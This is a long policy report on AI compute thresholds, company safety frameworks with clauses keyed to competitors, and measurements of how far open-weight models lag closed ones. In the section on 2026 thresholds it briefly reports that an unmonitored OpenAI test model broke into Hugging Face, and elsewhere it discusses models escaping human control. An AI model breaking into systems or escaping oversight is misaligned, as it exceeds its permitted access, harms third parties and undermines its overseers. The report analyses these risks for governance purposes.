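New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million, as well as models distilled from them at a cost above $5 million. The distillation clause matters because a developer can copy much of a large model's ability into a smaller one below the compute threshold. As chips get cheaper, a training run of 10^26 operations eventually costs less than $100 million, so even without amendment, the bill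 would have come to cover only larger runs.

New York's bill originally went further than the other laws. It would have set an absolute threshold for release by forbidding developers to deploy a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as a hundred deaths. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that removed this ban and set a revenue test of $500 million, bringing the act close to California's law. Neither state's compute threshold rises automatically with the frontier.

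### How many models each threshold will cover

Any fixed compute threshold covers more models every year. The training compute of leading models has recently grown by a factor of four to five each year. At that rate, the largest training run grows tenfold relative to a fixed threshold about every year and a half. In April 2025, Kumar and Manning tried to forecast what this would mean for regulators by 2028.

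They first projected the growth of total compute used for AI from two estimates, 3.4-fold a year from one source and 6.3-fold a year based on past training runs. They gave the first estimate three times the weight of the second, for a rate of about 4.1-fold a year. They then assumed that 40 percent of the compute would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028.

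Kumar and Manning then divided this compute among models. In data from 2017 to 2023, each tenfold step up in model size class had received roughly ten times as much compute in total, so about 90 percent went to models within a factor of ten of the largest. The largest model would take between 5 and 50 percent of a year's training compute, typically near 16 percent. They ran a program 1,000 times with different assumptions, each time filling every size class with random models until its compute ran out.

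The table gives the median forecasts, with 90 percent intervals in brackets.

| Threshold | What the forecast counts | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | All models released by the end of the year | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | All models released by the end of the year | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |
| Above 10^27 FLOP | All models released by the end of the year | 2 (0–5) | 27 (9–56) |
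| Within 0.5 orders of magnitude of the largest model | New models in that year | 7 (2–16) | 8 (3–17) |
| Within 1 order of magnitude | New models in that year | 15 (6–29) | 15 (7–35) |
| Within 1.5 orders of magnitude | New models in that year | 22 (11–46) | 23 (11–55) |

The counts for fixed thresholds include all models to date, so they have to be converted to new models per year before the rows can be compared. Based on the medians, about 32 new models would pass 10^25 FLOP in 2026 and 48 in 2028, while the number within one order of magnitude of the largest model would stay at 15.

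The number of models within one order of magnitude of the largest depends on the largest model's share of the year's training compute, and growth in the total doesn't change it. Suppose the largest model takes 16 percent of the total and the models within one order of magnitude of it average 40 percent of its size. Each then uses 6.4 percent of the total, and the 90 percent available to them is enough for 14 models. If the largest model took 5 percent, there would be room for 45 models, and if it took 50 percent, for only four or five. This is why the rank-based forecasts have steady medians but wide intervals. The upper end for 2028 is five times the lower end, compared with three times for the 10^25 threshold.

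The actual number could also vary from year to year, even though the median is steady. From 2020 to 2023, the number of models within one order of magnitude of the largest was 7, 19, 16 and 11. A regulator that hired enough staff for 15 models a year would have had too many staff in some years and too few in others.

Kumar and Manning take confidence from a test in which their intervals contained every count from 2020 to 2023. But they had fitted the method to data from those same years, which makes the test weaker evidence. Their median estimate for 2021 was 9 models within one order of magnitude, less than half the real number.

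Later counts test the forecast better, but there are few of them. Epoch AI counted about 30 models above 10^25 FLOP in April 2025, six of them from the previous two months. At that pace the total would have reached about 55 by the end of the year, somewhat above the forecast's median of 45 but inside its interval of 32 to 64. Two models were above 10^26 FLOP in April, and the forecast was 3 to 11 by December. There is no reliable public count for 2026 to compare with the forecast of 77, because few developers publish their training compute.

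The actual number is probably higher than the median. The forecast relies on a database of notable models, which misses many smaller ones, and models trained with 10^25 FLOP become small relative to the frontier as it advances. But some models in the count fall outside the EU's rules because they are available only in China or only make images. The number is also uncertain. *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) gave a range of 25 to 2,007 for the number of models above 10^25 FLOP between August 2025 and August 2026.

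### Which way the number should move

Erben and colleagues, who also wrote for the Commission's research service, advised raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 FLOP. They thought that 10^25 would cover too many earlier-generation models that probably pose no systemic risk, and that regulators should focus on the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

If better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute each year, a compute threshold meant to catch a fixed level of danger should fall, at least until society has adapted to that danger. A threshold used as a substitute for rank should instead rise with the largest training runs.

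Erben and colleagues also considered a threshold that follows the frontier automatically, such as one order of magnitude below the largest known training run. They saw three problems. Developers couldn't plan, because someone else's training run might change their legal duties. The threshold would miss gains from better algorithms. And leading companies could influence it by choosing what to disclose. For example, if a company announced a run of 10^28 FLOP, the threshold would rise to 10^27, and a rival's model trained with 5 × 10^26 would no longer be regulated. Erben and colleagues preferred continuous review by a body with its own technical staff, though this would take more money and judgement, and providers would be less certain about when the threshold might change.

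### Compute as a first filter

Some critics reject compute thresholds however they are adjusted. In a 2024 essay quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), Sara Hooker, who headed the research lab Cohere For AI, argued that the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing". She called hard-coded thresholds shortsighted and likely to fail.

Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper based on Hooker's essay, gives examples of small models that beat large ones. In one, Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperformed Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. The gap between the two models is smaller in training compute, which is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. Llama-3 8B was trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon on 3.5 trillion, so Llama used about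 a fifth as much compute, though it has only about a twentieth as many parameters. The example still supports Hooker, because the model trained with less compute performed better.

Cohere, which develops models and so has an interest in the outcome, also thought that existing models probably did not meet the thresholds. This was wrong for the EU's threshold, as Epoch AI's data include four models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2023. Cohere did not want to abandon thresholds altogether, and its suggestions included thresholds that change over time and additional measures of risk.

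In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) reply that Hooker misjudges the purpose of the thresholds. They agree that compute is a crude proxy for risk and should not decide which safeguards a model needs. They think it should serve as a first filter, used to identify models that regulators should look at and to make companies examine them. Evaluations of a model's capabilities should then determine its safeguards. A filter has to be easy to apply and available early, and a developer can estimate training compute before training begins, when there is no model to evaluate. A compute threshold also spares small companies, because only rich ones can afford very large training runs.

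Using a compute threshold to decide which models to evaluate is a good answer to the complaint that such thresholds catch harmless models, since those models face only some paperwork and testing. It is a weaker answer to the complaint that thresholds miss dangerous models, because a model below the threshold may never be evaluated. Heim and Koessler themselves cite estimates that improvements after the main training run can help a model as much as 5 to 20 times the training compute would. That can exceed the difference between the EU's threshold and California's.

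Specialised models can be even further below the frontier. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, set a threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general threshold.

Thresholds based on training compute also leave out the compute a model uses to answer. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that a user could make a model below the threshold as powerful as one above it by letting it work for much longer on each problem. This has limits, since an older model may not be able to make good use of 100,000 times as much compute. A threshold that included this compute would depend on what each customer does with the model, which a developer cannot report before training. CERRE's *AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025), from a Brussels think tank, expects training compute to quickly become a poor proxy for risk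 as distillation, fine-tuning and small specialised models improve.

Under the EU's law, the Commission can partly correct for this by designating a model that used less than 10^25 FLOP. SB 53 grants no equivalent power, so a dangerous model below 10^26 operations stays outside its frontier rules until the legislature changes the definition.

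## Company safety frameworks and comparison with competitors

California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework but lets them choose the thresholds in it. Most have chosen absolute ones. Several frameworks also let the developer relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a similar model with weaker ones, so a dangerous model's safeguards can depend on what other companies do.

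### From test result to release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) shows the usual steps most clearly. It sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three risks: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives someone with basic training meaningful help in making a known threat. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can do all the engineering itself through connected laboratory equipment.

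Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses a dangerous request, because attackers may find a way around refusals. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, reviews the results. It can conclude that the model is below the threshold or has crossed it, or ask for slower tests such as laboratory studies.

For a model at High, staff list the ways it could contribute to severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. They choose safeguards against each and measure how well these work. The committee then makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decides whether to release the model. A model at Critical needs safeguards during development too, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it.

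The release of a High model therefore depends on whether its safeguards are good enough, for which the framework gives examples but no pass mark. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 text, calls the standard for High models "super vague".

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July, and Anthropic still listed it as current in December. Two of the policy's four thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons. The lower is the ability to help people with basic technical training make known types, and the higher is the ability to replace the few specialists who could design new ones. The other two thresholds concern AI in a position to sabotage important work, and AI that automates research or greatly speeds it up.

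Earlier versions of Anthropic's safety framework listed the controls required at each level of capability. The company found such lists too rigid and now looks for a strong argument that catastrophe is unlikely. Its chief executive and a designated safety officer judge that argument in a risk report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months.

Google DeepMind's framework sets "critical capability levels". In September 2026 Google added "tracked" levels below the critical ones for misalignment and for weapons of mass destruction, according to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026). A month later, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assessed a new model against both the tracked and critical levels for weapons of mass destruction. The tracked level gives Google notice that a model is approaching the critical level, unless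 the model passes both levels at once.

All of these thresholds depend on how much a model helps someone compared with a baseline. OpenAI compares a novice using the model with one using the tools available in 2021. In Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, the example baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Fixing the date keeps the threshold absolute. Suppose a novice succeeds at some dangerous task 5 percent of the time with 2021 tools, 30 percent of the time with chatbots already on sale, and 35 percent of the time with a new model. The new model adds 30 percentage points over the 2021 tools but only 5 over the chatbots, so a company using the later baseline might call it harmless.

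### When the tests give no clear answer

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger safeguards, known as ASL-3, before it knew whether the model needed them. These safeguards included classifiers that scan conversations for dangerous content and better protection of the weights against theft. Williams and colleagues cite the company's explanation that capability evaluations are difficult and that a model close to a threshold takes longer to assess.

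The burden of proof decided the matter. Since October 2024, Anthropic's policy had required an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold, so doubt was a reason to apply stronger safeguards. This is sensible because needless safeguards cost money and inconvenience some biologists, while missing ones could help somebody start an epidemic. It is also easier to apply to a closed model, because the developer can loosen the classifiers later if the model turns out to be harmless. A developer with the same doubt about an open-weight model could only delay its release.

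By September 2026 Anthropic treated another model, Claude Opus 5.5, as having reached the threshold for known weapons, according to the model's system card. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold for novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in his post *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that such tests would detect a step change in advance.

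Anthropic's experience supports his doubt. Its first policy required a buffer, with tests designed to give warning while models were still a sixfold scale-up away from a threshold. The company dropped that requirement in 2024 because it could not predict with any confidence how large the buffer should be. The higher threshold is also harder to test directly, because although researchers can recruit novices for a laboratory trial, the specialists whom a model would have to replace may number only a few hundred worldwide.

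### Two thresholds that companies reached in 2026

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, meaning it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI had to halt development of a model at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards.

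Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had paused work on Astra, stopped about two weeks of other training and put its largest training run on hold. Another of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. OpenAI had not been monitoring that model because it underestimated what the model could do. It then made monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs, which required about 20 percent more computation. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the first model to be labeled Critical and described the stronger safeguards that its release would require.

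An absolute threshold did change what OpenAI did, at some expense. But OpenAI had expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical, and it announced the rewrite only two weeks before giving Astra that label. It was still writing part of the standard when it already had a model to judge. At the end of September, when OpenAI also shelved a later version called GPT-6.1 Astra, its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described the company's rules for documenting the safety of training runs as still in preparation.

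Anthropic had trouble defining its threshold for automated research. A model reaches the threshold if it could replace all of the company's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost. The company also counts the threshold as met if AI doubles the pace of AI progress. If a normal year multiplies the effective scale of training by 9, a year at double the pace multiplies it by 81, as two normal years would.

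In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that ruling out an earlier version of this threshold was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it liked. In July it added that a steady or slowing pace would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Although this made the threshold harder to reach, Anthropic stated in a November 10 filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold, judging by its rate of progress and what it expected of future models, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). In the system card for Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, the company put that model below the threshold but called the assessment uncertain.

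### Thirteen frameworks and six comparisons

Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) counted thirteen published safety frameworks in October 2025. Under at least six of them, a competitor's model could affect how the developer handles its own.

| Company and version | What the comparison can change | Conditions or limits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | It may lower required safeguards if another developer passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent ones | It must acknowledge the overall risk and urge the US government to act |
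| OpenAI, April 2025 | It may adjust safeguards if another developer has a High or Critical model without comparable ones | Rigorous confirmation, no meaningful rise in overall risk, a public announcement, and safeguards still better than the competitor's |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | It may change the security level for a model not meaningfully different from public models with weaker security | Covers security levels, which protect against theft |
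| Meta, February 2025 | A model is critical only if the harm would not happen without that particular model | Meta does not explain how it tests this |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | It considers what a model adds to tools already available, including open-weight models | One part of a broader risk assessment |
| Amazon, February 2025 | It considers help beyond public research and existing tools | Other AI models may or may not count as tools |

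OpenAI's and Anthropic's clauses apply once a model has crossed a threshold, and they explicitly lower the safeguards. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon make the comparison earlier, when deciding whether the model has crossed a threshold. Suppose two companies release equally capable models and either one is enough for an attack. Read literally, Meta's test would treat neither model as critical, because the attack could still happen with the other, even though withholding both would have prevented it.

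Clauses comparing a company with its competitors spread quickly. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" and after consulting governments. It broadened the exception in October 2024. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their own comparison clauses in February 2025, and OpenAI followed in April. The companies may have copied one another or reacted to the same competition. Google retreated slightly in September, when it removed a line from its February text that made adoption of its whole protocol depend partly on what others adopted.

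Anthropic has since replaced its clause with other comparisons, and DeepSeek's December 2026 policy compares each new model with the best open and closed ones. If the other five companies have kept their clauses and DeepSeek has kept its policy, at least seven companies now have policies that include comparisons with competitors. The EU's Code of Practice also permits this kind of comparison for protection against theft.

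### Anthropic's rewrite

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says that Anthropic's original policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level of capability. In May 2025, Anthropic still promised in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without measures to keep the risk acceptable. In February 2026, it separated the steps it will take regardless of what others do from more ambitious steps that it recommends to the whole industry but will not promise to follow alone.

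The clause about lowering safeguards is gone, but competitors now matter more to the policy than before. Its main commitments to delay apply to "highly capable" models, which are those past the threshold for automated AI research:

- If Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained.
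- If all competitors with such models can make that argument for theirs, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall safety, and will delay until it can.

No comparable provision covers the case the old clause addressed, in which a competitor has such a model and protects it badly. Anthropic writes that it would still strongly consider a pause in cases the list leaves out, and it has shown some willingness to do so. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on November 30, 2026 the company paused the general release of new advanced models.

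Anthropic's duty to hold back is rank-based in an unusual way, because it is strictest when the company leads. This has some logic, since waiting postpones the danger when the company is ahead but may only lose it customers when it is behind. However, Anthropic must know what its competitors are about to build, and it concedes that it will often lack this information.

The new policy makes the marginal-risk argument harder to use quietly. If that argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, must both approve the risk report. The report must also compare competitors' capabilities and safeguards with Anthropic's own and describe what the company did to warn the public and press for regulation.

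### Why a company would match a weaker competitor

Anthropic used to argue that once another developer had released a dangerous model without equivalent protection, lowering its own safeguards would add only a small risk. OpenAI reasons that such a release limits how much its own safeguards can achieve. Williams and colleagues find this intuitively reasonable. Because safeguards are expensive and slow down releases, they also suspect a commercial motive, which no framework mentions.

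Anthropic also argues in its 2026 policy that if one careful developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. This argument about influence is better than the one about small increments, because it can justify continuing to compete without justifying weaker safeguards. How much it justifies depends on how the company uses its position.

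Other industries also compare risks, but usually against a different reference point. European transport regulators apply the principle that a new system must be at least as safe as the existing state of the art. In virus research, people sometimes argue that one more laboratory adds little risk if several already work with the same virus, but those laboratories are under strict government supervision.

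### Checking a competitor's model

To use such a clause honestly, a company has to establish three things, and Williams and colleagues see trouble with each.

1. The competitor's model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic could not settle this quickly even for its own Claude Opus 4. A competitor's published results may exaggerate or may come from tests that aren't comparable. If the company overestimates the other model, it weakens its own safeguards in response to a danger that doesn't exist.
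2. The competitor's safeguards are weaker. Companies keep some safeguards secret, and an outsider who questions the model cannot see all of them. Different techniques can also protect equally well.
3. Weaker safeguards would leave total risk about the same. The company has to decide how large an increase is "meaningful", and then which safeguards it can relax and by how much.

If a company is 80 percent sure of each answer and the errors are independent, it has about a 51 percent chance of being right on all three. But the errors are probably correlated, because a company that hopes to save money has reason to underrate its competitors' safeguards and overrate its own. Companies have occasionally tested each other's models, which helps answer the first question and perhaps the second.

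### When total risk would stay the same

Even with perfect information, the argument about misuse only works under certain conditions. Williams and colleagues name three and doubt all of them.

A competitor's less protected model can help only attackers who know about it. A terrorist may never have heard of the least protected model and may use the most famous one instead. If that model then loses its safeguards, he gets help he would not otherwise have found.

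Switching must also be easy. Switching between two chatbots usually is, but running a large open-weight model takes hardware and some skill. Somebody who already pays for a closed model may not bother to switch, or may try and fail.

Finally, the two models must be no more useful together than one of them alone. Williams and colleagues think this condition is unlikely to hold, since models have different strengths. One might be better at planning an attack and the other at writing the code for it.

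The argument is weaker still for accidents. If a chatbot sometimes gives dangerous health advice, the harm grows with its number of users. A company with 100 million users that copies the lax standards of a competitor with 10 million exposes ten times as many people as the competitor does.

A second risky model adds nearly all of its own loss-of-control risk to that of the first. If each independently has a 1 percent chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is 1.99 percent. Two escaped models might also make each other more dangerous. OpenAI's clause covers every area the company tracks, including self-improvement, where this problem is most acute.

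A court might not accept the argument either. Williams and colleagues imagine a man who works in five asbestos mines, any two of which would have been enough to make him ill. Each owner can say that the man would have fallen ill anyway, but in some countries the courts would hold all five liable. An AI company that adopted a safeguard and later dropped it could hardly claim that the risk was unforeseeable.

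### How standards could erode

Williams and colleagues describe two ways in which these clauses could lower safety across the industry. One is a race to the bottom, in which the least careful company sets the standard for everyone. One company releases a dangerous model with poor safeguards, several others invoke their clauses within weeks, and companies that did not want to lower their standards follow because they are losing customers.

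The other is the "boiling frog", in which risk rises too slowly for anyone to object. Suppose the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe is 1 in 1,000, and six companies each regard a 10 percent increase in that total as small. Once a year, each company relaxes its safeguards enough to raise the risk by 10 percent from the level its competitors have already brought about. After four years and 24 such increases, the risk has grown by a factor of 1.1^24, or nearly ten, to about 1 in 100.

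The total drifts because the baseline moves with each adjustment. If the companies had agreed to keep the total within 10 percent of its original level, the first adjustment would have reached the limit and the second would have exceeded it. The fixed dates in OpenAI's and Anthropic's capability thresholds prevent this kind of drift when the companies judge what a model can do, but their comparison clauses allow it when they decide how well to protect the model.

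### OpenAI's conditions

OpenAI wrote its clause with a race to the bottom in mind. The clause requires OpenAI to remain more protective than the other developer, so two companies with the same clause could not keep undercutting each other. Both would stop lowering their safeguards before reaching the level of the developer that triggered the clause.

A company could relax its safeguards a lot and still be safer than a careless competitor. Suppose the careless company's model carries a yearly risk of catastrophe of 1 in 1,000, and five careful companies' models carry 0.1 in 1,000 each, for a total of about 1.5 in 1,000. If the five relax until each is at 0.9 in 1,000, they are all still safer than the careless company, but the total rises to about 5.5 in 1,000. OpenAI's other main condition, that overall risk must not rise meaningfully, ought to prevent this. But the framework gives no figure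 for "meaningfully", and each company would assess only the risk added by its own change.

The duty to announce an adjustment is probably the most useful condition, since it gives governments and critics a chance to object. But a competitor's carelessness could still influence an ordinary release decision without OpenAI invoking the clause or telling anyone. Under the framework, OpenAI's safety committee considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", including competitors' models and their safeguards, when it decides whether safeguards are sufficient for any High model.

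Competition can also raise standards. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a "Race to the Top". He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies then almost always become more interested in that practice. He has an obvious interest in this account, but OpenAI's framework offers some support for it. In it, OpenAI acknowledges that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework influenced its criteria for choosing which dangers to track. Anthropic also commits to making a significant effort to match any clearly better safeguard that a competitor has adopted at comparable cost, though not necessarily to delaying a release for it.

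No company appears to have used its clause to lower safeguards. Williams and colleagues mention no case up to October 2025, and Anthropic wrote in its July 2026 policy that the situation in which a careful developer pauses while careless ones press on had "not yet arisen". OpenAI would have had to announce an adjustment, and it instead added safeguards after Astra neared the Critical threshold. It would be much harder to tell whether comparisons with competitors have affected decisions at Meta, Microsoft or Amazon, because these companies can count a competitor's model as one reason for finding that a new model is below the threshold. A company that does so has no safeguards to lower and nothing to announce.

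## Measurements of how fast followers catch up

A company that compares its model with a competitor's, or a regulator that permits models that are a year behind, has to measure how far one model is behind another. Analysts have often estimated this gap for open-weight models, and most recent estimates put the best ones two to ten months behind the best closed models. This range is wide enough that a rule requiring a six-month lag would permit a model under some estimates and forbid it under others.

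### From a score to a number of months

yaroslavvb writes the calculation in one line, as D − T. D is the date on which an open-weight model came out, and T is the earliest date on which any closed model had reached the same score.

Raschka applied this to Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot. He used the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, and Moonshot published its weights on November 4, 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was the first closed model to reach that score, on September 1, so the lag at release was 64 days. By December 3 nobody had published a better open-weight model, so the lag had grown to 93 days.

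Between releases, the lag of the best open-weight model grows by one day every day. If a better open-weight model comes out every four months, and each is two months behind on the day it appears, the lag climbs from two months to six and then drops back to two, for an average of four. In general, the average is the lag at release plus half the time between releases. An analyst who measures the lag only on release days would therefore report two months instead of the four-month average.

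The result also depends on whether Chinese models are included. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, came out on December 1, 175 days after Claude Fable 5 reached its score of 323. Without the Chinese models, the lag at the start of December would have been nearly twice as long.

The measured lag also depends on how uncertainty in the scores is treated. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 came out on April 20, 2026 and scored 151.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 the previous November, so by these scores Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind. But the margins of error on both scores are several points wide. Epoch AI recalculates the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counts an open-weight model as having caught up with a closed model if it scores higher in at least 5 percent of these recalculations. If Kimi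 K2.6 passed this test against every closed model released before February 5, when Claude Opus 4.6 came out, its lag would be two and a half months.

Epoch AI calculated its four-month average by repeating this comparison for every day from January 1 to May 28, 2026. The average would be six months if the open-weight model had to score higher outright.

### The main estimates

Epoch AI's earlier estimate, from October 2025, covered models released since January 2023. It measured how long open-weight models took to reach each score, then averaged over scores instead of days. The average was 3.5 months, with a 90 percent interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months, which Epoch AI described as about three months. Because the two methods differ, the rise from three months to four is weak evidence that the gap has grown.

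The most careful measurement for hacking may be AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* from July 2026. AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and finding flaws in websites. GLM-5.2, published in June by the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. There GLM-5.2 only got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence, because it has few such networks and a model may get stuck because it plans poorly rather than because it lacks hacking skill.

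The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the same model that month. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also rated the model's hacking ability as equal to Claude Opus 4.6's. It rated the model's overall ability as equal to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months old when GLM-5.2 came out.

In October, Epoch AI estimated a longer lag in hacking. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored 160 on a version of the ECI built from cybersecurity tests. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 157 in March and GPT-5.5 scored 162 in April, so closed models had passed 160 six to seven months earlier.

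Part of the difference from AISI's estimate arises because AISI measured the lag up to each model's release, whereas Epoch AI measured it up to October. GLM-5.3 was already out by August 21, when Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) praised it in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*. Measured up to that day, the same scores would have given a lag of four to five and a half months.

Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) used a different scale, the length of the tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take a person. It found that open-weight models lagged closed ones by about 4.4 months. The task length of closed models doubled every 5.5 months, so it grew by a factor of 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, over that lag. When the best closed model can do a 12-hour task, the best open-weight model can therefore do a task of about seven hours.

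| Date | Measure | How far behind |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Time for a model that fits on a consumer graphics card to match the frontier (Epoch AI) | A year or less |
| October 2025 | ECI, average since January 2023 (Epoch AI) | About 3 months, or 7 points |
| Spring 2026 | 17 separate benchmarks | 8–10 months on private tests, 4–6 on public ones |
| May 2026 | ECI, average since January 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months, or 8 points |
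| July 2026 | Hacking tasks and simulated networks (AISI) | 4–7 months |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 against American models (CAISI) | About 6 months overall, 4 in hacking |
| September 2026 | Length of tasks completed (Mozilla) | 4.4 months |
| October 2026 | ECI for cybersecurity (Mantell and Stewart) | 6–7 months |
| December 2026 | Artificial Analysis Progress Index (Raschka) | 64 days at release, 93 days on December 3 |

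Epoch AI found that open-weight models are further behind in hacking than in general, while CAISI found that they are less far behind. A regulator therefore can't estimate the lag in dangerous skills by applying a standard correction to the general lag.

### How the choice of benchmarks changes the answer

Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced on July 16, 2026, had a different lag on every index. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) compares two of them. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, Kimi K3 scored between Claude Fable 5, then 37 days old, and Claude Opus 4.8, then 49 days old, which is a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months. Its preliminary ECI score fell between those of two OpenAI models from February and March, a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. Raschka found a lag of 95 days on the Progress Index, counting to the day the weights became public, which was after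 the announcement.

The Intelligence Index gives a fixed 58 percent of its weight to agent tasks (in which a model acts over many steps) and short programming problems, both strengths of Kimi K3. Kimi K3 was much weaker in advanced mathematics, where it scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older.

The ECI instead estimates each benchmark's difficulty, the ability at which a model would score 50 percent, and its slope, which measures how sharply scores rise with ability. A model's expected score is then 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty))).

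Suppose the slope is 0.2, the best open-weight model has an ability of 150, and the best closed model has an ability of 158. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 154, they would score 31 and 69 percent. On an easy benchmark with a difficulty of 130, they would score 98.2 and 99.6 percent. The gap in ability is the same in both cases, but someone who saw only the easy benchmark might conclude that the open-weight model had caught up.

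A developer can also choose which results to publish. Moonshot reported results for Kimi K3 on 35 benchmarks. The model beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, but none of the 35 tested hacking, biology or chemistry. When the British and American institutes later tested its hacking ability, Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent, against an average of 76.2 percent for the top American models (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

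### Public tests and private ones

Developers can train their models on tasks that closely resemble those in a public benchmark, or on its actual questions if these have leaked into the training data. Training this way raises a model's score more than its ability on other work. It is much harder with a private benchmark, because outsiders cannot see the questions.

In the comparison of 17 benchmarks, open-weight models lagged closed models by about twice as long on private benchmarks as on public ones. For each score, such as 40 or 45 percent, the comparison measured the time from when a closed model first passed it to when an open-weight model did. OpenAI's o1-preview, for example, passed several such scores in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 passed them 4.3 months later.

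In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 also trailed GPT-5.5 by more on a private test than on a public one. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of repairing software, GLM-5.2 scored 75 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 81 percent. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting a program in another programming language, they scored 42 and 78 percent. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in programming, but on PortBench it scored well below the older Opus 4.6.

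Tuning to public tests is probably not the whole explanation. PortBench may be harder or test different skills. The 17-benchmark comparison also has errors that could make open-weight models look worse. Testers who want to keep their questions private often run Chinese models on other companies' servers, which sometimes run them badly. The private tests were also not equally private for all developers, since OpenAI had access to part of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark.

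Everyday work also provides some evidence that public benchmarks make open-weight models look better than they are. Cloutier and colleagues, who write for SemiAnalysis, found that Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on the benchmarks they selected, but they preferred Fable for their work. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own office, such as designing graphics and analysing data. Mantell and Stewart report that the open-weight models struggled even with the well-defined tasks, on which the best closed models did well. In Interconnects' *What comes next with open models*, an analyst who follows these models closely estimates that they are 6 to 18 months behind, a longer lag than nearly every benchmark-based estimate.

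### Is the gap shrinking?

Cloutier and colleagues found that open-weight models are catching up with closed ones faster. They divide the history of language models into three eras and measure how long open-weight models took to match the first leading closed model of each. This time roughly halved with each new era, and was 8.5 months for the reasoning models that began with o1-preview and 4.8 months for the agents that began with Claude Opus 4.5. Three eras are weak evidence of a trend, and the last figure would be six months if they had started from GPT-5.2, which did better than Opus 4.5 on their benchmarks.

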